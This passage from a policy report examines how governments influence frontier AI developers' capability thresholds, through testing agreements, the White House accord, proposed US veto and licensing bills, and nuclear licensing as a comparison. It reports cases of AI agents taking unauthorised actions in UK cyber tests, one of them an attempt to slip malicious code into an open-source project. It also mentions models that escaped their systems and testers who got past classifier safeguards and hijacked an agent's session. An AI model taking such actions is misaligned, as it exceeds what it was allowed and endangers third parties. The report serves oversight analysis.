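Finally, because governments pass laws and buy software, a company may cooperate with an institute in the hope of lighter rules or for fear of losing a contract. There is little direct evidence of these motives, since companies seldom admit changing a safeguard to please a customer.

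### From the Seoul commitments to testing agreements

Governments first secured a formal role in developers' thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments (archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

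The companies agreed to define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". This wording leaves the final decision to each company, which could reject its government's view, or decide that asking for one was not appropriate, and still keep its promise.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government is their home government. The UK co-hosted the summit and had one of the first testing institutes, but it could advise these companies on thresholds only as another "trusted actor".

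The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help judge whether their frameworks are adequate. The EU's Code later included a similar duty.

At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A shared threshold would have given officials a standard to compare with a developer's own threshold. No such shared threshold was known by early December 2026.

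Testing advanced faster, and in August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports.

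The three agreements named in that headline date from 5 May 2026. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and to keep the government informed about what models can do. Its announcement does not mention safety frameworks or thresholds.

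Britain's AI Security Institute likewise calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute says it wants to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

### What changed after government tests

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two institutes.

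Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers system before and after it released the models. The testers found a general way around the system. Anthropic then restructured the safeguard instead of just blocking that method, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Anthropic also credits the institutes with testing its assumptions and identifying where its threat models (its accounts of how an attacker might cause harm) might need more evidence. Developers rely on threat models to decide where to set thresholds, so this advice was closely relevant to the thresholds, but Anthropic does not report changing any of them.

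OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases. The first involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

In the second case, the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and corrected settings that had let harmful material through unchecked. By OpenAI's account, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI does not mention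 delaying either product or changing a threshold.

The institutes confirm the companies' general account but add few details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and then refers readers to the two companies' blog posts, as the UK institute does. The companies therefore chose which findings the public would see. Although they had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products, they had little reason to mention advice they had rejected.

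In results published in 2026, the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during tests of hacking ability, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. It said this setup did not reflect commercial use, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged that both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. In response, it paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, but it is not known to have changed what it treats as a dangerous level of hacking ability.

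Governments have also affected releases, but the known cases do not clearly involve an institute. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls in mid-June 2026 to make Anthropic take the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually.

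The government used legal power against Anthropic but only made a request of OpenAI. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House to explain its criteria for evaluating models and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

| What changed | Example | Did an institute cause it? |
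|---|---|---|
| A test result | 19 unauthorised actions recorded in cyber tests, 17 involving Mythos 5 (2026) | Yes, the UK institute ran the tests |
| A safeguard | Anthropic restructured its classifiers; OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent and strengthened its biological safeguards (2025) | Yes, according to both companies |
| A release | Anthropic took two models offline; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners (June 2026) | Not known; the government used export controls in one case and a request in the other |
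| A threshold | None publicly reported | Not known |

The empty last row is not surprising. When a tester gets past a filter, the developer can see the failure and usually knows what to fix. But an official who says that an 80% threshold is too high is giving an opinion about risk, and the developer may disagree.

An institute may still have privately led a developer to change a threshold. Zhu compared framework revisions and found that developers' own accounts left out many material changes, so a reader could easily miss both a new threshold and the reason for it.

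### A secret threshold of the government's own

The US government now has its own capability threshold for frontier AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". The threshold depends on a model's advanced hacking abilities and is secret, according to 高. Under a voluntary framework, developers give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access to a covered model before release.

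The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. The government's threshold also does not replace the developer's. A model that crosses it becomes a candidate for early access, but the company's own framework still determines whether the model needs more safeguards. If a model crossed the government's threshold while remaining far below the company's, officials would have good reason to ask the company about the difference.

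Secrecy makes the threshold harder to game, because a developer cannot train a model to score just below a number it does not know. It also prevents a developer from arguing that the number is wrong.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told 高 that the system amounts to "soft compliance". She thinks a company could not really refuse if the White House decided its model threatened national security. The restrictions of June 2026 support her view.

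Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to review its framework for testing AI models. Officials said they would share the details only with those companies and would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Advocacy groups asked Trump to release it in a letter of 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

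The groups have a good case for publishing most of the framework. Publishing the hacking tests would let developers prepare for them, but disclosing who gets early access or what happens if officials dislike the results seems less risky.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

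- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

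The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

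Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and no agency has to approve the result. The White House called the January standards "minimum internal standards", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own, though this is unconfirmed.

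The companies also decide whether the standards will affect capability thresholds. A developer that monitors biological capabilities needs some idea of what level should worry it, so it could sensibly include its thresholds in the standards. But none of the announced commitments requires a company to set a threshold, lower one or submit one for review. The December statement emphasised controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, a natural priority after that summer's escapes.

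The outside auditor will judge whether the controls work. In Variant 1 of the test case, where the threshold was 80% from the start, the auditor could confirm that the developer had monitored the model and recorded its 68% score, but the accord gives the auditor no standard for judging whether 80% is too high.

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though her firm could profit from stricter requirements. Each company hires its own auditor, and no public body is responsible for checking that the auditor is competent.

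The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms the same way. A state attorney general might argue that a company deceived consumers if it publicly promised to hire an auditor and then did not. That argument would be harder to make about a promise to "aim" to hold a meeting, because such a promise is much harder to break.

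The prospect of law may give the companies another reason to comply, because the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

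The task force's leaders also warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not say how they would respond to either.

### Objections to relying on goodwill

A company can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the British government, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Neither side has said that the relationship is over, or whether the institute will get the model later.

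Anthropic's reason for refusing is unconfirmed. It offers Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but Ticong points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. The refusal might look like retaliation because it came weeks after the institute reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, but Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident, which could be a more innocent explanation. The institute could not insist on access, so before release it could not check Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

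Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that refusing has consequences, since Anthropic's decision soon became news. They can also argue that compulsion would produce worse tests. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes, built special versions for it and met its staff almost every week. A company facing a fine would probably have its lawyers check every answer first. This argument is good when both sides want a better filter, but much weaker when they disagree about a threshold, because the developer can hear the objection and leave the threshold unchanged.

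Dependence on access could also make an institute too lenient. The UK institute says its evaluations benefited from the in-depth access that Anthropic and OpenAI provided, and it might lose access to the next model if it published a harsh report. CAISI has a further difficulty because it is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. However, the UK institute did publish its findings on Mythos 5, and governments, not developers, fund both institutes. Several bills would give bodies like these legal powers, which would make them less dependent on companies' goodwill.

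Finally, a company may gain an unearned endorsement. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both institutes, along with METR, as having tested its models. The statement is accurate, and the Seoul commitments include disclosing such involvement. But many readers will assume that a government approves of the models it tests, and some will assume that this approval covers the company's thresholds, which the institute may never have examined. An institute could prevent much of this confusion by stating, with each test, whether it also reviewed the developer's thresholds and what it thought of them.

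## Proposals to let a regulator approve or veto

Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed giving public bodies the legal powers that CAISI and the UK institute lack. Some proposals would let a regulator decide whether a company may train or release a model. Others would let it judge the company's safety framework or set the capability threshold itself. No American legislature had enacted such a power by early December 2026.

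If the regulator hasn't decided in time, some of these designs let the developer release the model and others make it wait. American drug law has used both approaches. Under a 1938 act, a company could normally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval.

### SB 1047 in California

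Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first American bill on frontier models to pass a state legislature. Its 8 April 2024 version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, if doing so would be significantly harder without the model.

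The developer made this determination itself and certified the basis for it to the Division under penalty of perjury. It did not need the Division's agreement before starting training.

A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety protocol. The protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, which amounts to a capability threshold. It also had to meet any other criteria that the Division set in guidance. Setting these criteria was the strongest power over thresholds in the versions of the bill discussed here. For example, the Division could have tried to require that no biological threshold exceed 60% on a named test, though developers would probably have argued that guidance could not go that far.

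In the text of 5 June, the California Legislature kept the Division's criteria but now required only that the developer have "reasonable assurance" that its model was not hazardous. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The Legislature also limited the bill to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power.

Two weeks later a committee proposed further changes, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The changes would place the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two chosen by legislative leaders. The Division could update the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. But the committee's list of what a protocol must contain no longer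 included the Division's criteria.

The same amendments introduced something close to prior approval, given by private auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a model. The committee insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was accurate, since no state official would have decided whether a model could be released.

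Wiener removed the Division in August, after Anthropic and other companies objected to it. The final bill kept the Board and enlarged it to nine members. The Board would approve regulations, written by another state agency, on which models were covered and how auditors should work. Annual audits replaced the pre-release certificate, and developers had only to consider the state's guidance. The standard fell from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Legislators also limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

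Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

By then legislators had already removed both the Division's criteria and the auditor's certificate. The vetoed bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. In Variant 1 of the test case, where the developer set its threshold at 80% from the start, the state could have tried under that bill to stop the release of the model that scored 68%. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains neither the ban nor the power to seek an injunction.

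### Permission to train

A regulator can intervene earliest by licensing training. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar recommendation to the US Senate, calling for a new agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and to withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers.

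*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, recommends that governments set up processes for writing safety standards and require developers to register and report. To enforce the standards, it discusses giving a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. It treats licensing as an option to examine and does not include a draft statute, so it sets no deadline for licensing decisions. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company could not go ahead while it waited for a decision.

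A licensing authority would know less before training than before a release, because an untrained model has no test scores. It could examine only the developer's forecasts, security and plans for testing. It could refuse a licence to a developer whose biological threshold was 80%, or grant one on condition that the developer lower it to 60%. If the finished model scored 68%, the authority would need a further power to stop its release.

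A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban would leave less to an official's judgment and would not depend on any developer's threshold, but someone would have to decide which systems count as superintelligence. It is unconfirmed whether the department could also refuse permission to train less capable models.

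Senator Becker's California bill, with its limits on computing power, would restrict training indirectly.

### Permission to release

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined drug-style approval for AI in *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and making a government licence depend at least partly on the results. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. An AI regulator could similarly specify, for instance, how many novices must take part in a biological trial and how much help from the model would be too much. The developer's own threshold would then have no legal effect on the release.

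Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend simply copying the FDA. They point out that an AI model is harder to define as a product than a pill is, that much of the risk is unknown, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. They suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

Bills in Congress have mostly stopped short of this design. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, would prohibit anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer had joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would not require the department to approve the release. The developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include the code, training data and weights. The fine would be at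 least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit.

But the department could not refuse a release because of the test results. It would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. If its testers found that the model scoring 68% could help novices build a weapon, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it the next day. The bill does not mention developers' capability thresholds. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test, and a developer that had answered every request could apparently release its model while testing continued.

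The bill postpones the question of licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no later action in June 2026. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office appears to repeat the testing programme, since one of its titles has the same headings.

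Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, sets a time limit on pre-release testing. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would use its tests to write guidance on security threats, which the developer could choose whether to follow. After 21 days, the developer could release the model even if the NSA had not finished.

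The Attorney General would have to give a developer that skipped this step seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A developer that failed to do so would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill could therefore take a model off the market temporarily, but only because the NSA had not received it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill as introduced.

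*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, finds a similar limit in another proposed federal framework, which would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The paper notes that CAISI could not block a model and that developers could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed.

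An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced it at the end of 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended shortly afterward. The office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before release, according to ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. It is unconfirmed whether the office could have refused permission to release a model.

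The closest Congress has come to a real veto is a bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

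This would cover Variant 1 of the test case, because a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still breach a duty of care. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. If officials did nothing, a model would still go on sale unless the final text required developers to wait.

The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said a committee could not consider a bill until after the November election. No text was known to have been published by early December.

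### Emergency orders

Two House bills would let officials stop a model without requiring every developer to ask permission first. Both appeared in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

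Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

In Variant 3, where testers easily get past the developer's only filter, an official could use either power if evidence showed the weakness might soon lead to a catastrophe. An 80% threshold would rarely create an emergency by itself, and the developer could keep that threshold for its next model, as it could under the EU's Article 93. Both bills leave a model available until someone issues an order.

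### Approval of a framework or a safety case

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have outsiders judge frameworks. Federal rules would set minimum requirements for a framework's contents, and government-licensed private verifiers would examine it. The Act defines an assessment as a review of the framework's adequacy, which goes further than the Illinois audit of whether a developer adheres to its framework. In Variant 1, a verifier could conclude that an 80% threshold was too high to manage the risk.

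A developer that broke the act could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. It is unconfirmed whether an unfavourable assessment would count as a violation or delay a release, or how long a verifier would have to finish the assessment. The outcome would also depend on the federal rules, because a verifier could much more easily reject an 80% threshold if the rules included a level of acceptable risk.

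The idea of licensed verifiers predates the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Each AI company must choose one and follow its rules. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that lets its clients miss those outcomes. Whether a developer needed permission before a release would depend on its regulator's rules.

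Other proposals also use private review but give it less force. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if they obtained certification from private bodies designated by the Attorney General. Certification would have been voluntary. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, verifiers licensed by CAISI would audit frontier developers to identify critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If a verifier found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it.

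The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private verifiers are necessary. It points out that only about five companies build frontier models, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a private verification industry, which does not yet exist.

A regulator could instead review a safety case, which is an operator's structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Offshore oil regulators already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) adapts the method to AI. The developer begins with a claim, such as that releasing a model will not cause an unacceptable risk of a biological attack, then divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

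The developer of the model that scored 68% might argue that novices gain little from the model's help, that its filter stops most dangerous requests and that staff would notice the rest. If testers got past the filter by rephrasing their requests, the claim about the filter would fail and the regulator could reject the whole case. In Variant 1, the developer would have to show why a model that scores below its 80% threshold is safe, and could not simply cite the threshold.

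Buhl and colleagues discuss safety cases as a tool for companies' own decisions and as a possible government requirement. Someone would still have to define "safe enough" and decide whether a developer must wait for a reply. A law that only required developers to submit a case would give the regulator a review power, while one that required the regulator to accept the case before release would give it a veto.

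### A threshold set by the regulator

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, which would limit developers' discretion more directly. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold states how likely or severe a harm is allowed to be. They recommend that, for now, companies set their own risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

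Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological catastrophe. If ten people a year would use the model to attempt an attack, it may raise each person's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000. The developer then has to find the test score at which the model provides that much help. If studies put that score at 60%, the capability threshold should be 60%, and a developer that chose 80% would have to explain why its calculation differed.

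The method's results depend heavily on guesses, such as how many people would attempt an attack. If 100 people a year would, the permitted increase falls to about 1 in a million, and the capability threshold probably has to be lower too. Koessler and her co-authors think risk estimates are currently too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. Their proposal also does not specify what other powers a regulator would have. Publishing a risk threshold would not delay a release unless the law forbade companies to exceed it.

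Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The standards could in principle include binding capability thresholds, but it is unconfirmed whether the bill allows that, or lets the board reject a developer's own threshold or bar a release. By 8 October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

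Warner's earlier bill would have the government define dangerous capabilities for a narrower purpose, to help determine which models developers must give to the NSA. An AI Risk Board at NIST would develop tests to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. A developer could still use a different threshold for its safeguards.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked Congress for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. They also asked Congress to let states add stricter rules, but they did not specify a threshold or ask for a veto over each release.

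### Federal pre-emption

Several federal proposals would also take powers away from the states through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. In March 2026 Schatz and other senators introduced a bill to repeal the order, shortly after the White House renewed its call for pre-emption, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

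According to Mills, the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. The Act would require large developers to publish frameworks, and CAISI would write "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). During the suspension, California, New York and Illinois probably could not enforce the framework duties in their own laws, although developers and states might disagree about whether a rule on releasing a model concerns development or deployment. New York's DIGIT could also lose the chance to write more demanding rules on how developers describe their thresholds, and CAISI's voluntary standards would not replace those rules.

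*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its broad pre-emption.

The FRONTIER Act narrows the pre-emption to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum. It also lets state attorneys general who opt in enforce the federal act. A state might therefore lose the right to enforce its own rules on frameworks but be able to sue under the federal rules, which carry much higher penalties than California's.

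The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would also override state AI laws. It is unconfirmed whether the override would affect lawsuits under general law, such as California's case against OpenAI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no pre-emption clause, so state duties would continue alongside the federal tests.

### The designs compared

| Power | Proposal | Who decides, and by what standard | If nobody decides | Status in early December 2026 |
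|---|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse permission to train | Development licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | A licensing authority, under safety standards still to be written | The company may not train | Research proposal |
| To refuse permission to release | Drug-style approval (Carpenter and Ezell) | A regulator, from the results of required experiments | The model waits | Research, with doubts about the fit |
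| To block a release | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The federal government, if it judges a model unsafe; courts can review | The model probably goes on sale | Talks stalled in September; no text known |
| To seek a court order | SB 1047, final version | A court, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The model goes on sale | Vetoed in 2024 |
| To order an emergency stop | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | The Commerce Secretary or Homeland Security, if a catastrophe threatens | The model stays available | House bills from July 2026 |
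| To judge a framework inadequate | FRONTIER Act | A licensed private verifier, under federal minimum requirements | Unconfirmed | House bill from July 2026 |
| To judge a safety case inadequate | Reviewed safety cases (Buhl and colleagues) | A regulator, if the law gives it that role; "safe enough" still needs a definition | Depends on whether the law requires acceptance | Research proposal |
| To set the level | Risk thresholds (Koessler and co-authors) | A regulator, by how much risk it will accept | Companies use their own | Research proposal |
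| To set binding standards | Schatz–Warner bill | An AI Safety Board; its power over thresholds is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Introduced in September 2026 |
| To test, without a veto over results | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy tests; the developer decides | A cooperating developer may apparently release | No action after referral, as of June 2026 |
| To test, without a veto over results | Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA tests; the developer decides | The developer may release after 21 days | Introduced |

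## How nuclear, aviation and offshore regulators treat limits proposed by operators

Reactor operators, aircraft manufacturers and oil companies also draft many of their own safety limits, because they usually know their equipment better than regulators do. But they normally need a regulator's agreement before they can start. American nuclear regulators write the operator's limits into its licence. Aviation regulators set a target and judge the manufacturer's evidence that it has met the target. British offshore regulators accept or reject the operator's whole safety argument, while Norway leaves oil companies more choice.

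### Nuclear limits that become part of a licence

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a power reactor in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires its application to propose limits and conditions for running the plant, and to summarise the reasons for them. The company derives these technical specifications from its safety analysis of how the plant would behave in accidents such as a burst coolant pipe. The NRC may add its own specifications. The final set becomes part of the licence, so a company that breaks the limits violates its licence.

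The NRC uses coolant pressure to illustrate how a limit follows from the safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the limit in the specification is also 1,325. The company cannot run the plant at a higher pressure than the one it used to show that the plant is safe.

A reactor usually has several limits guarding against the same danger. The safety limit protects the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in. The specifications also set the point at which automatic equipment must act to keep the plant from reaching that limit. If the plant still exceeds the safety limit, the company must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and find the cause. It may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

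Other specifications set the lowest acceptable performance of safety equipment. If a backup pump fails, the company must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow, such as repairing the pump within a fixed time.

Google's alert thresholds resemble a reactor's automatic settings, but Google may reset them itself, whereas a reactor operator needs an amended licence to change a setting in its specifications. In Variant 2 of the test case, the developer raises its threshold from 60% to 80% two weeks before release. Under a system like the one for reactors, the 60% threshold would apply until the developer persuaded the regulator to accept the change.

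### Plant changes that need no permission

A reactor operator makes many small changes every year, such as installing a new valve, and the NRC does not want to approve each one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets the operator change its plant or procedures without amending the licence if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria.

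Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction the company has already analysed. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another covers any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radiation, such as the metal casing around the fuel.

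The last criterion, on methods of evaluation, is the most relevant to AI. A company may not freely replace the method it used in its safety analysis, but it may adjust the method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that purpose. California and New York place no such restriction on AI developers, which can keep a threshold but switch to a harder test.

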